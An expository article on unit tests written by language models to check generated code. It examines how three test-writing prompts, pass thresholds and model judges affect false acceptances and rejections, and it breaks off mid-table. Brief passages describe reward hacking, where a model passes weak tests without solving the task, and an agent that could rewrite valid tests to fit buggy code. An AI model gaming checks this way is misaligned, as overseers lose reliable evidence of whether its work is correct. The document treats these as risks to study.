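# Unit tests written by language models as a check on generated code, and how the prompt affects their quality

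## How model-written tests are used to check generated code

A unit test is a small automatic check on one piece of a program, usually a single function. It runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct output. Programmers have traditionally written unit tests by hand, which can take more than 15% of development time. Language models now write many of them, often for code that a language model also wrote. People use the results to decide whether to accept a program, which of several programs to keep, or which programs to train another model on.

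The test writer is the model that writes the tests. A candidate solution, or candidate, is a program that the tests should check. A reference solution is a program that researchers take to be correct and use to judge both tests and candidates. Some prompts give the test writer only the problem description, while others add one or more existing candidates. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, reviewed 178 studies and found that 164 of them used or evaluated prompting. A change of prompt is useful if it makes the tests catch real bugs without rejecting correct code.

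The practice took shape with *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which had the same model write both the candidate solutions and the tests for them. The prompt put a placeholder where the function's body would go, added a comment about checking the function's correctness, and began an assertion for the model to complete. Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected up to 500 tests per problem and used them to pick one candidate out of 100. With the strongest version of OpenAI's Codex, this raised the share of problems solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Developers of training data then adopted the idea in pipelines where models write both the solutions and the tests that screen them. Researchers still compare other methods with CodeT, for instance in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

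### Where the expected output comes from

The running example from here on is an invented problem: "return the second-largest distinct value in a list, or None if there is none". A model generates the candidate `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the next-to-last element. The candidate is wrong because sorting keeps repeated values. Whether a test exposes the mistake depends on both its input and its expected output.

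| Input | Expected output in the test | Faulty candidate `sorted(xs)[-2]` | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,2] | 2 | returns 2, passes | returns 2, passes |
| [5,5,3] | 3 | returns 5, fails | returns 3, passes |
| [5,5,3] | 5 | returns 5, passes | returns 3, fails |
| [7] | 7 | crashes, fails | returns None, fails |

A test with the list [3,1,2] doesn't reveal the fault because the list contains no repeated value. A test with [5,5,3] reveals it if the expected output is 3. If the expected output is 5, the faulty program passes and every correct program fails.

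Testing researchers call the source of a test's expected output the oracle. An oracle is easy to get when a trusted program exists. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, collected up to eight human-written solutions for each programming-contest problem, ran them on the test inputs, and kept the outputs of programs that agreed with each other. Older test generators such as EvoSuite ran the code under test and recorded its behaviour as the expected result. This is useful for catching later changes, but it assumes that the code is already correct, as Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) point out in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. For example, if `sorted(xs)[-2]` is meant to return the second-largest distinct value, recording its output on [5,5,3] would make the wrong answer, 5, the expected output.

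Without a reference solution, the problem description is the only legitimate source for a test's expected output. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) state as a principle in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* that the specification has to justify the expected result, whatever program is available. In the earlier example, the test writer must notice the word "distinct", discard the second 5 and arrive at 3 without running a program, which means solving the problem by hand for one input. *DuET* (2026) divides test writing into choosing inputs and predicting outputs, and describes predicting outputs as the part that remains difficult.

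Inputs that expose errors in code also tend to be harder for the model writing the test, which must predict the correct output. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), models asked to break faulty code generally found more inputs that exposed errors than models without that request, but they got the expected outputs wrong more often.

### Two kinds of error, and the pass threshold

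A valid test is one that a correct program passes, but a valid test isn't always useful. For example, [3,1,2] with expected output 2 is valid but doesn't catch this bug. A false acceptance occurs when a wrong program passes the tests, and a false rejection occurs when a correct program fails them. Papers on model training usually call these false positives and false negatives.

Weak test inputs usually cause false acceptances, and wrong expected outputs false rejections. The test that expects 5 for the input [5,5,3] causes both.

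The harm an invalid test does depends on the pass threshold τ, the share of tests a candidate must pass. Most pipelines set τ = 1, which requires passing every test. Suppose a suite holds three tests: [3,1,2] with expected output 2, [5,5,3] with 3, and the invalid [7] with 7. The correct program passes two of the three and the faulty candidate passes one. At τ = 1 both are rejected, while at τ = 0.6 only the correct program is accepted. But if a suite has ten easy lists like [3,1,2], with correct expected outputs, and a single [5,5,3] with expected output 3, the faulty candidate passes ten of eleven tests, about 91%, and is accepted at τ = 0.9. A lower threshold can therefore accept correct programs that fail invalid tests, but also faulty programs that fail valid ones. Adding tests involves a similar tradeoff, since each new test may catch a bug or may itself be invalid.

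False rejections can also be unevenly distributed. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, which are similar to unit tests. It found that false rejections were concentrated in checkers that reject every valid solution. Its researchers read sixteen selected checkers and traced 119 rejections to conditions that the task never imposed, such as refusing a permitted way of representing the answer. Eight of the sixteen had passed some of their own trial runs because those runs used only solutions that the faulty condition allowed.

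### Four uses of the tests

**Filtering training data.** A strong model writes solutions to many problems, and only those that pass model-written tests go into another model's training set. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, define the filter as keeping a solution if it passes at least a fraction τ of the tests. The filter discards many correct solutions, mostly to hard problems. Of 100 Python solutions that model-written tests had rejected, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers.

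False acceptances also do harm. On identical problems, training on solutions that passed beat training on solutions that failed by 3 percentage points. That gap is fairly small, given that the better set passed 85% of its tests on average and the worse set 5%. A few wrong programs in the data should do much less harm. False rejection therefore looks like the more harmful error in filtering, although no single experiment there compares the two directly.

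When tests are used to choose among candidate programs, only the ranking matters. Both programs in the table fail the invalid test on [7], so it leaves their order unchanged. The test that expects 5 for [5,5,3] ranks the faulty candidate above the correct one. An invalid test therefore harms selection when it accepts a faulty program and rejects a correct one. Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" if some generated candidate passes it and the reference solution does not.

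CodeT partly compensates for faulty tests by grouping candidates that pass exactly the same tests, then scoring each group by multiplying its number of candidates by the number of tests they pass. On a HumanEval problem about whether all numbers in a list lie below a threshold, 30 candidates that mishandled the boundary passed 226 tests, while 61 correct ones passed only 218. The correct group still scored higher, 13,298 to 6,780. The method relies on incorrect programs failing in different ways. It failed on a problem with an ambiguous phrase about summing the first and last values of a list, where the highest-scoring group also added the values in between.

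Model-written tests can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever passes the tests. The Qwen Team (2026) point out in *The Verification Horizon* that false acceptance (passing wrong code) reinforces wrong behaviour, and false rejection (failing correct code) penalises correct behaviour. They class reward hacking, where a model exploits a weakness in the check to pass without solving the task, as a special case of false acceptance.

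False acceptance is the greater danger here because, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, the same wrong program passes the same weak tests on every attempt. If the tests are valid but use only lists of two or more numbers without a repeated maximum, `sorted(xs)[-2]` earns the full reward each time, and training does not steer the model away from it. An invalid test that no attempt can pass mostly wastes effort, because under τ = 1 every attempt gets zero and the reward does not separate good attempts from bad.

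*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained coding models on deliberately corrupted test results and concluded that tests need not be perfect to be good enough for training. Its main experiments, however, used equal rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected code, whereas a missing test can only cause code to be wrongly accepted. This difference may matter, because *Rate or Fate?* (2026) cites earlier findings that an imbalance between the two errors can cause severe mode collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety.

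**Giving feedback to a coding agent.** A coding agent is a model that edits code and runs commands in a loop, and a failed test prompts it to change something. False rejection does the most harm in this setting if the agent treats the tests as fixed. If a test wrongly expects 5 for the input [5,5,3], such an agent will edit a correct program until the test passes, and the simplest edit that works introduces the bug. A false acceptance only leaves an existing bug in place, though it also ends the search for it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, warn that a model's tests give a false sense of correctness when they repeat the error in its code.

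Designers have tried to make agents less dependent on invalid tests. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the agent may revise either the code or the tests after a failure. This lets it correct an invalid test, but it could also change a valid test to match incorrect code. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a filter that could be used before such a loop. The filter runs the tests against several generated programs and discards any test that is invalid according to the consensus of the results.

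### How researchers measure the tests

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The faulty candidate has one line, so a test on [3,1,2] reaches 100% coverage but misses the fault. The invalid test on [5,5,3] also reaches 100%. Shi, Luo and colleagues note in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) that a test with a wrong expected output still adds to coverage, and that ordinary inputs can run the same lines as boundary cases. Some researchers measure coverage on the reference solution instead, as in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024). If the reference has a separate line that returns None, full coverage at least requires an input such as [7], although the test's expected output for that input can still be wrong.

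*Mutation score* is the share of small, deliberately introduced program faults that the tests detect. Changing the −2 in the faulty candidate to −1 or −3 makes it return 3 or 1 on [3,1,2], where the test expects 2. The test detects both changes, so it scores 100% on these two mutants, but it does not detect the original bug. Mutation testing also needs tests that pass on the program being tested. Zhao and colleagues observe that this requirement discards exactly the tests that expose the program's bug. In the example, it would discard the test that expects 3 for [5,5,3] and keep the one that expects 5.

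One study used 11 models and 318 Java methods with known bugs. Coverage and mutation score helped compare the models when they were shown code without the bug. When the code might contain the bug, coverage became unreliable and mutation score did not apply. Generated code may be wrong, so neither measure deserves much weight when checking it.

*Fault triggering* and *fault detection* come closer to measuring whether tests catch faulty code. Konstantinou and colleagues say a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution, whatever output the test expects. It detects the fault if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference. A test with the input [5,5,3] triggers the fault with either expected output, but detects it only if the expected output is 3. The difference between the two measures therefore shows how many tests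 have an input that triggers the fault but a wrong expected output.

Model-written tests can expose far fewer wrong programs than their inputs would allow when their expected outputs are wrong. Liang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, to write five tests per problem from the description alone. Before any special training, its test inputs could have exposed 24.06% of the wrong programs with correct expected outputs. The tests as written exposed 12.23%, and only 28.59% of them were fully correct.

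Fault detection can also mislead, because a suite gets credit for one good test even if its other tests are wrong. For example, a suite that pairs [5,5,3] with 3 and [7] with 7 detects the bug but, at τ = 1, rejects every correct program. Only a separate count of false rejections reveals this problem. Triggering and detection also depend on which faulty programs the researchers collected.

*Pass@1* is the share of benchmark problems that a model solves with its first answer. It measures the model's code directly and model-written tests only indirectly. To evaluate those tests, researchers use them to filter training data or to select an answer, and see whether pass@1 goes up. The running example would count as solved or unsolved depending on the benchmark's own tests. If their only input were [3,1,2], the incorrect `sorted(xs)[-2]` would count as a success. Such errors are common in at least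 one well-known benchmark, APPS, where 60% of the programs that pass the tests are wrong, according to He and colleagues.

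## What the three test-writing prompts ask for

Gureja and colleagues wrote three prompts to produce the tests that filter their training data, intending each to yield a harder suite than the one before. The minimal prompt gives the model only the problem. The structured prompt adds a candidate solution and some existing tests, while the contrastive prompt shows several candidate solutions and asks for tests that they fail. An appendix prints all three prompts in full, and its wording differs in a few places from the description in the body of the paper. The appendix wording matters more, since it is presumably what the model read.

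### The minimal prompt

The minimal prompt first asks for code that tests "the following instruction" in a given programming language and with a given testing library, and then states the problem. Next, it asks for at least three different tests, and at least two with inputs "that are not trivial". The last sentence specifies the format of the reply. The prompt doesn't mention edge cases, errors or speed.

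A model might reply with the suite below for the running example, which is to find the second-largest distinct value in a list. This suite, like the others in this section, is invented.

```python
import unittest

class TestSecondLargest(unittest.TestCase):
    def test_typical(self):
        self.assertEqual(second_largest([3, 1, 2]), 2)

    def test_repeated_maximum(self):
        self.assertEqual(second_largest([5, 5, 3]), 3)

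    def test_single_value(self):
        self.assertIsNone(second_largest([7]))
```

The faulty candidate `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes the first test and fails the other two. But a weaker suite could just as well have met the quota. The faulty candidate passes a test with negative numbers, `[-4,-1,-9]` with expected output `-4`, and one with a longer list, `[10,40,20,30,50]` with expected output `40`, and both tests are arguably non-trivial. Gureja and colleagues explain in the paper that they wanted inputs beyond the simple or typical ones, but the prompt doesn't define what counts as non-trivial, so the test writer decides.

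The suite also has to call the function by name. The minimal prompt shows no code, so the test writer can learn the name, here `second_largest`, only from the problem description. If the description omits the name, the test writer must guess, and a wrong guess makes every candidate fail regardless of its logic. The other two prompts largely remove this risk by showing code.

### What the library and format clauses are for

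The library clause names unittest for Python, JUnit for Java, cassert for C++ and console.assert for JavaScript. Every suite in a language then starts and reports failures in the same way, so a program can run thousands of suites without a person reading them. But the four libraries report failures quite differently from one another.

| Language | Library | What happens when a check fails |
|---|---|---|
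| Python | unittest | That test fails, and the others still run |
| Java | JUnit | That test fails, and the others still run |
| C++ | cassert | The whole program stops |
| JavaScript | console.assert | A message appears, and the program carries on |

According to the documentation of Python's *unittest*, the test runner identifies tests by method names that begin with "test". Tests use *unittest*'s assertion methods instead of Python's ordinary `assert` statement so that the runner can gather all the results into one report. One of these methods, `assertRaises`, checks that a call produces a particular error, which is useful for the later prompts because they include requests for error handling. JUnit's *Assertions* page lists the Java equivalent, `assertThrows`. JUnit also has `assertTimeout`, which fails a test if the code takes longer than a set time.

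C++ works less well for partial credit. Under the C++ standard, a failed assertion prints a diagnostic and calls `abort()`, which ends the program. In their C++ prompts, Gureja and colleagues tell the test writer to put its tests in the main function, so if the third of eight tests fails, the last five never run. This doesn't matter at τ = 1, where one failure is enough to put the code below the threshold. At a lower threshold, the filter needs the share of tests passed, which a single run can't provide if any test fails.

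JavaScript has the opposite problem. In an example on MDN's *console* page, part of a widely used reference for web developers, a failed `console.assert` writes an error message and the loop around it continues. A filter therefore has to check for these messages, because one that only checks whether the program crashed would accept a candidate that failed every assertion.

The format clause for Python and Java limits the reply to the imports and the test class, inside a markdown code block so that a program can extract the code. The word "only" in the clause keeps out explanations and should also keep the model from adding its own solution. If the model defined its own `second_largest` in the same file as the candidate, the tests could check that version instead.

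For C++ and JavaScript, the prompts add that the solution is already imported, but they are adapted a bit carelessly in places. The C++ version still asks for a test class although the tests belong in the main function, and the structured JavaScript prompt asks for one although `console.assert` doesn't need it. The minimal JavaScript prompt asks only for test code. A strong model can probably handle these contradictions, but they could cause some suites to fail to run.

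### The structured prompt

The structured prompt starts with the same request, then adds a candidate solution and existing tests, which come from the minimal prompt according to the body of the paper. The test writer should produce at least four tests that differ from the existing ones and "aim to generate 8 diverse tests in total". At least four need non-trivial inputs. The new tests should target more edge cases, exercise different parts of the code, and check error handling carefully.

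The table shows a suite that a model might write after seeing `sorted(xs)[-2]` and the three tests above. The last column traces a correct program that starts with a common check for empty input, `if not xs: return None`, then removes repeated values and sorts the rest.

| Input | Expected result | Origin | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,2] | 2 | existing | passes | passes |
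| [5,5,3] | 3 | existing | fails | passes |
| [7] | None | existing | fails | passes |
| [] | None | new | fails | passes |
| [4,4,4] | None | new | fails | passes |
| [-1,-1,-8] | -8 | new | fails | passes |
| [2,9,9,2] | 2 | new | fails | passes |
| None instead of a list | raises TypeError | new | passes | fails |

Most of the new tests are good. An empty list and a list of identical values are easy for a programmer to forget, and the problem description determines the correct output for both. The final test came from the request for error handling and checks an input that isn't a list, but the problem never states what should happen in that case. The correct program returns None and fails the test, while the faulty one accidentally raises a TypeError and passes. At τ = 1, this one test causes a false rejection. At τ = 0.8, the correct program is accepted because it passes seven of the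 eight tests, and the faulty program is rejected because it passes only two.

The instruction to test "different parts of the code" directs the test writer's attention to what the candidate contains, which helps if the code has many branches and one of them is wrong. But `sorted(xs)[-2]` is wrong because it lacks a step to remove repeated values. The test writer can learn of that step from the word "distinct" in the problem, but not from the code.

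The prompt also calls the candidate "a code solution" without warning that it may be wrong. A test writer that trusts the candidate may copy its output on [5,5,3] and expect 5. The prompt gives no such warning about the existing tests and doesn't ask the test writer to check them, so a mistake from the minimal prompt can remain in the structured suite.

The required proportion of tests with non-trivial inputs falls from two in three to four in eight in the harder prompt.

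### The contrastive prompt

The contrastive prompt gives the problem and "a few candidate code solutions", asks for tests on which these solutions fail, and then lists further demands. The tests should:

- concentrate on edge cases, which the prompt explains as rare inputs;
- cover every category of output, so that a yes/no problem gets equal numbers of both answers;
- use many types of input, including invalid types;
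- cover basic inputs but aim at harder ones as well;
- include large or complex inputs on which a correct but slow program would fail.

It asks for five to eight tests on average and sets no quota of non-trivial inputs.

Suppose the test writer sees three candidates. Candidate A is the faulty `sorted(xs)[-2]`. Candidate B removes repeated values, sorts the rest and returns the next-to-last, or None if fewer than two remain. Candidate C is correct but slow. For each value it goes through the whole list again to collect the distinct larger values, and it returns the first value that has exactly one. A plausible suite would be:

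| Input | Expected result | A (faulty) | B (correct) | C (correct, slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,2] | 2 | passes | passes | passes |
| [5,5,3] | 3 | fails | passes | passes |
| [4,4,4] | None | fails | passes | passes |
| [] | None | fails | passes | passes |
| [1.5, 2, 2.0] | 1.5 | fails | passes | passes |
| the numbers 0 to 99,999 | 99,998 | passes | passes | runs out of time |
| the string "hello" | raises TypeError | fails | fails | fails |

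The clause about output categories is useful here because the answer can be a number or None, and a suite that expects only numbers would not catch a program that fails to return None when it should. Unlike the clause about invalid types, this clause adds nothing to the problem's requirements. The input [1.5, 2, 2.0] is a useful rare case because Python treats 2 and 2.0 as equal.

The test on "hello" is invalid because it expects an error that the problem does not require. Python can sort the letters of a string, so all three candidates return "l". But this is also the only test that candidate B fails, and the printed prompt gives the test writer a reason to write such a test.

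#### Which candidates should fail

In the body of the paper, Gureja and colleagues describe the goal as new tests that each make at least one candidate fail. The printed prompt wants "at least one of them" to fail "for each of the solutions provided above". If "them" means the tests, the natural reading is that every candidate should fail some test. The two versions look alike but reverse the order of the quantifiers:

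- Body of the paper: for every test, there is a candidate that fails it.
- Printed prompt: for every candidate, there is a test that it fails.

With candidates A and B, a suite can meet the version in the body using only valid tests. Every test would need an input that exposes A, such as [5,5,3], and B could pass them all. The printed version also requires B to fail at least one test. Because B is correct and fast, only an invalid test can make it fail. Candidate C, however, can fail a valid test of speed.

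The printed sentence can also be read a third way, as asking for a single test that all the candidates fail. The "hello" test would meet that request. If any candidate is correct and fast, this reading also requires an invalid test.

The version in the body also has problems. If all the candidates are correct and fast, no valid test can make any of them fail. This version also rules out easy tests that every candidate passes, such as [3,1,2], whereas the printed prompt asks for tests of basic inputs. And according to the body, the test writer also receives an initial test suite, but the printed prompt doesn't include one.

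A model may ignore the literal request and write valid tests that expose any bugs it finds. Still, the prompt makes no exception for correct candidates and doesn't tell the model to check the expected outputs against the problem. The conflict should arise more often as the models that write the candidates improve, because more candidates will be correct. How often it produced invalid tests is unknown, because the human reviewers in the same paper started from programs that the minimal suites had accepted or rejected, and did not review the contrastive suites.

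#### When slow programs should fail

The last demand is for tests that even a "correct but un-optimized" program fails. This is reasonable in programming contests, where the problem states a time limit and a maximum input size, and a program that exceeds the limit doesn't solve the problem. The running example has no time limit, so rejecting candidate C adds a requirement, and how slow is too slow depends on the machine and the filter's cutoff.

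Large inputs also make it harder to determine the expected output. The numbers from 0 to 99,999 are convenient because the answer is obvious. A list of 100,000 random values would expose more kinds of mistakes, but the test writer could not work out the answer by reading it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) ran its more demanding generated tests on programs already taken to be correct. It treated timeouts on many of them as a warning that the input was too large for a pass/fail decision, and then dropped problems where the generated tests rejected more than 25% of these programs. On one problem, the added tests cut the false-positive rate from 32.91% to zero and rejected only three of the supposedly correct programs, which turned out to have bugs. On another, only 48.19% of the supposedly correct programs still passed, and some of the tests were invalid or ambiguous.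 Counting only the wrong programs caught would have hidden this problem, because the false-positive rate there also fell, from 6.66% to 0.14%.

### Requirements that the problem never stated

Good programs often check their inputs, so it makes some sense to ask for tests of error handling. Gureja and colleagues seem to regard it as part of correctness, since the prompt they gave to models that judged solutions directly, without tests, also asks about invalid input types and efficient code. But a test needs one definite expected result, and a program given a string instead of a list might reasonably raise a TypeError, raise a ValueError, return None or treat the letters as values. Unless the problem statement specifies one of these, the test writer has to pick one, and correct programs that behave differently fail the test.

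Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how often generated tests fail correct programs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tests for small Python functions, such as splitting a sum of money or parsing Roman numerals. One prompt contained a short description of the task and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases. The other added the detailed rules and an instruction to write one test per rule. Both called for the same number of tests, and the researchers used a hidden, hand-written test suite to determine which programs were correct. Tests written without the rules failed 33% of the correct programs, while tests written with the rules failed none.

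The figure without the rules rose to 68% in a variant where the Python standard library defined the correct behaviour. The library had presumably appeared many times in the test writer's training data, but the test writer still got its less obvious behaviour wrong.

These rates probably overstate the problem for other kinds of task. Haeri and Ghelichi deliberately chose descriptions that omitted edge cases, and supplying the rules made no difference on well-specified algorithmic problems. The direction of the effect still carries over to the structured and contrastive prompts, because both ask for tests of abnormal inputs without restricting them to cases where the problem description determines the correct output.

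Tests that catch most bugs can still enforce invented requirements. Haeri and Ghelichi also tried a generator of property-based tests, which check general rules on many random inputs instead of single expected outputs. It caught 28 of 30 bugs but also enforced requirements that the specification didn't contain.

### What a model judge meant by "harder"

To check that the three prompts produced harder test suites, Gureja and colleagues had another model judge which of two suites was "more challenging". They used 100 problems, 25 each in Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript. The judge was Cohere's Command-R+ according to the paper's text, but Command-A according to the caption of the results.

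| Comparison | First suite harder | Second suite harder |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal against structured | 8 | 92 |
| Structured against contrastive | 36 | 64 |

The judge read the suites but did not run them. Its prompt defined a challenging suite by six criteria: broad coverage, diverse cases, realistic scenarios, negative testing (invalid or unexpected inputs), performance under load, and security. Several of these overlap with instructions in the test-writing prompts: diversity and error handling in the structured prompt, and invalid types and large inputs in the contrastive prompt. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the test writer followed its instructions, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the tests, because none of the criteria concerns whether the expected outputs are right.

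In the running example, the invalid test on "hello" would count in a suite's favour as negative testing. A test that expects 5 for [5,5,3] would look just as challenging as one that expects 3.

The number of tests may explain much of the first result. A structured suite should have about eight tests and a minimal one may have only three, so a judge told to value broad coverage can easily choose the structured suite. Structured and contrastive suites have similar numbers of tests, and the judge favored the contrastive suites by a smaller margin, 64 to 36. Chance alone would produce a margin at least that large in the expected direction only about once in 300 times, so the judge did prefer something about the contrastive suites or how they were presented.

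One possible explanation is the order of the suites. The results list the supposedly harder suite second in both comparisons, and Gureja and colleagues report no run with the order reversed. This omission matters because *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that some judges, including Claude 3.7, tend to prefer whichever answer comes second, even when the answers are unit tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the least of this bias. A moderate preference for the second answer could account for 64 out of 100 but is unlikely to account for 92.

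In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only the wording around the code. Adding a distraction to the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. They recommend that anyone using a model as a judge swap the order of the two options.

Even if difficulty could be judged perfectly, the harder test suite might not be the better check. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a test writer, rewarding one for correct tests and the other for exposing wrong programs as well. After equal amounts of training, the second version chose inputs that could expose more wrong programs. But only 40.66% of its tests were fully correct, against 47.04% for the first version, and its correct tests exposed slightly fewer wrong programs, 13.67% against 14.36%. The harder inputs led to more wrong expected outputs, which cancelled the advantage.

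Valid tests can also be weak. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) evaluated coding agents on writing whole test suites from specifications for 165 open-source applications. Nearly all the tests were valid for both Claude Opus 5 (96.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (94.4%), but Opus caught 55.5% of the faults the researchers had planted, while Sol caught 37.7%. In one case, the specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the planted fault made it ignore the second. Sol's test missed the fault because it supplied only one path. Opus's test caught it by supplying two, although a second path hardly makes a test look more challenging.

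### What changes together between the prompts

Gureja and colleagues found that models scored about 3 points higher when their training data was filtered with structured suites rather than minimal ones, and that contrastive suites added about 1 more point. The prompts differ in the visible code, the edge cases and the number of tests all at once, so the gains can't be attributed to any one of them.

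| | Minimal | Structured | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | at least 3 | about 8, at least 4 of them new | 5 to 8 |
| Non-trivial inputs | at least 2 | at least 4 | no quota |
| Code shown | none | one "code solution" | several "candidate" solutions |
| Existing tests shown | none | yes | none in the printed prompt |
| Aim regarding the code | none | test different parts of it | make the solutions fail |
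| Edge cases | not mentioned | more of them | rare inputs, all output categories |
| Invalid inputs | not mentioned | error handling | invalid input types |
| Speed | not mentioned | not mentioned | inputs that defeat slow code |

Every row except speed changes between the minimal and structured prompts, and every row changes again between structured and contrastive. Some of these changes probably work against each other. Showing the code gives the test writer the function's name and inputs, which should prevent some invalid tests, but it can also lead the test writer to copy a bug into an expected output. Testing more edge cases should catch more faults, but the error-handling tests requested with them should reject more correct programs. The 3-point gain is the net effect of all these changes, and a prompt with only the helpful ones might have gained more.

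Gureja and colleagues varied only one of these features separately, the number of tests, while holding the prompt constant. They used one to four tests, fewer than the roughly eight in a structured suite. Separating the effects of the other changes would require intermediate prompts, such as the minimal prompt with a quota of eight tests or the structured prompt with the candidate removed.

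## What probability predicts about the number of tests

The minimal prompt specifies at least three tests and the structured prompt about eight. Even if the extra tests are no better than the first three, they change which programs the pipeline accepts. The effect depends on whether the pipeline requires a program to pass every test, requires it to pass a certain share of them, or picks the program that passes the most.

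### Requiring every test

Suppose each test is valid with probability a, independently of the others. A correct program passes exactly the valid tests, so it passes all k tests with probability a^k. If a wrong program passes each test with probability s, also independently, it passes all k with probability s^k. Both probabilities shrink as k grows, but s^k shrinks faster if s is smaller than a.

The table uses invented but plausible values, a = 0.85 and s = 0.6, and assumes that half the candidates are correct. The share of accepted programs that are correct is then a^k / (a^k + s^k).

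| Tests (k) | Correct programs kept | Wrong programs accepted | Correct share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 60% | 59% |
| 2 | 72% | 36% | 67% |
| 3 | 61% | 22% | 74% |
| 4 | 52% | 13% | 80% |

Going from one test to four makes accepted programs much more likely to be correct, but the share of correct programs that are accepted drops from 85% to 52%. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the general rule that each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by the rate at which it accepts correct answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here that ratio is 0.85/0.6, or about 1.42, so four tests turn even odds into about 4 to 1.

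Every correct program for a problem passes the valid tests and fails the invalid ones, so a single invalid test rejects them all. With one suite of four tests per problem, about 52% of problems therefore keep all their correct programs, and the rest lose all of them.

On a hard problem the test writer gets more expected outputs wrong. If a falls to 0.6, the share of correct programs kept falls from 60% with one test to 36% with two, 22% with three and 13% with four. If the pool starts with equal numbers of correct programs for easy problems (a = 0.85) and hard ones (a = 0.6), hard problems supply 41% of the accepted correct programs with one test, but only 20% with four. If s is still 0.6, the tests no longer separate correct programs from wrong ones, so half the accepted programs for hard problems are wrong however many tests there are. In practice s would probably fall too, because wrong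 programs also tend to fail invalid tests, but the tests would still reject as many correct programs. Gureja and colleagues found that stricter filtering with one to four tests removed hard problems disproportionately.

### Requiring a share of the tests

With a pass threshold τ below 1, a correct program can fail a few invalid tests and still be accepted. With four tests and τ = 0.75, a program may fail one, so a correct program is accepted with probability a⁴ + 4a³(1 − a). The next table compares τ = 0.75 with τ = 1 for four and twenty tests, again with a = 0.85 and s = 0.6.

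| Rule | Correct programs kept | Wrong programs accepted | Correct share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 tests | 52% | 13% | 80% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 89% | 48% | 65% |
| All 20 tests | 4% | 0.004% | 99.9% |
| At least 15 of 20 | 93% | 13% | 88% |

With only four tests, the lower threshold of 0.75 accepts nearly half the wrong programs. With twenty tests, it requires 15 passes and accepts about as many wrong programs as requiring all four of four, but it keeps 93% of the correct ones instead of 52%. As the number of tests grows, the share that a program passes settles near its probability of passing a single test, which is 85% for correct programs and 60% for wrong ones. A threshold of 0.75 falls between these rates, but a threshold of 1 is above both, so with enough tests it rejects nearly every program.

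One threshold has to work for many problems, which makes it hard to choose. On the hard problem with a = 0.6, a correct program passes about 60% of the tests, so requiring 15 of 20 keeps only 13% of the correct programs. Adding tests at the same required fraction would keep even fewer. A threshold low enough for that problem would accept most of the wrong programs on the easy one.

### Picking the program that passes the most

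Ranking programs by the number of tests they pass requires no threshold and can work even where most tests are invalid, as long as correct programs pass more tests than wrong ones on the same problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, choose the candidate that passes the most tests. Each of their "unit tests" contains several input-output pairs and counts as passed only if the program gets all of them right, so the strict rule still applies within each test. They found that selection kept improving up to 100 tests.

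When a correct program competes with a wrong one on k independent tests, each program scores a point for every test it passes. The correct program loses one point on an invalid test instead of being eliminated. If the correct program passes each test with probability a and the wrong one with probability s, the correct program's expected lead is (a − s)k. Random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of k, so the expected lead eventually outgrows it. With a = 0.85 and s = 0.6, the expected lead is a quarter of a point per test. If ties are broken at random, the correct program then wins 62.5% of the time with one test, 78% with four and 96% with twenty.

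*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about signal-to-noise ratio, the square of a measurement's average divided by its variance. It compares two measures of how similarly two programs behave on m test suites, their average agreement and whether they agree perfectly. The average has a ratio at least m² times as high, and the paper extends the argument to the share of tests a program passes. For a correct program in the running calculation, four tests give a ratio of 22.7 for the share passed and 1.1 for the all-or-nothing result. However, a less noisy measure does not necessarily rank programs better. In the paper's experiments, all-or-nothing measures correlated slightly better with true correctness, although measures that gave partial credit usually led to better choices.

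Ranking can fail when there are many wrong candidates, because only one of them has to score well by chance. If 50 wrong programs each have a 13% probability of passing all four tests, at least one almost certainly will. Even with twenty tests, of which 17 are valid, there is a 55% chance that some wrong program passes 17 or more and so ties with or beats every correct one. With 100 tests, that chance is close to zero.

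### Counting the programs that agree

CodeT handles lucky programs by counting agreement among programs as well as tests passed. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with four programs for adding two numbers and five generated tests, the last two invalid.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (invalid) | Test 5 (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, correct | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
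| P2, correct | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| P3, wrong | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| P4, wrong | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

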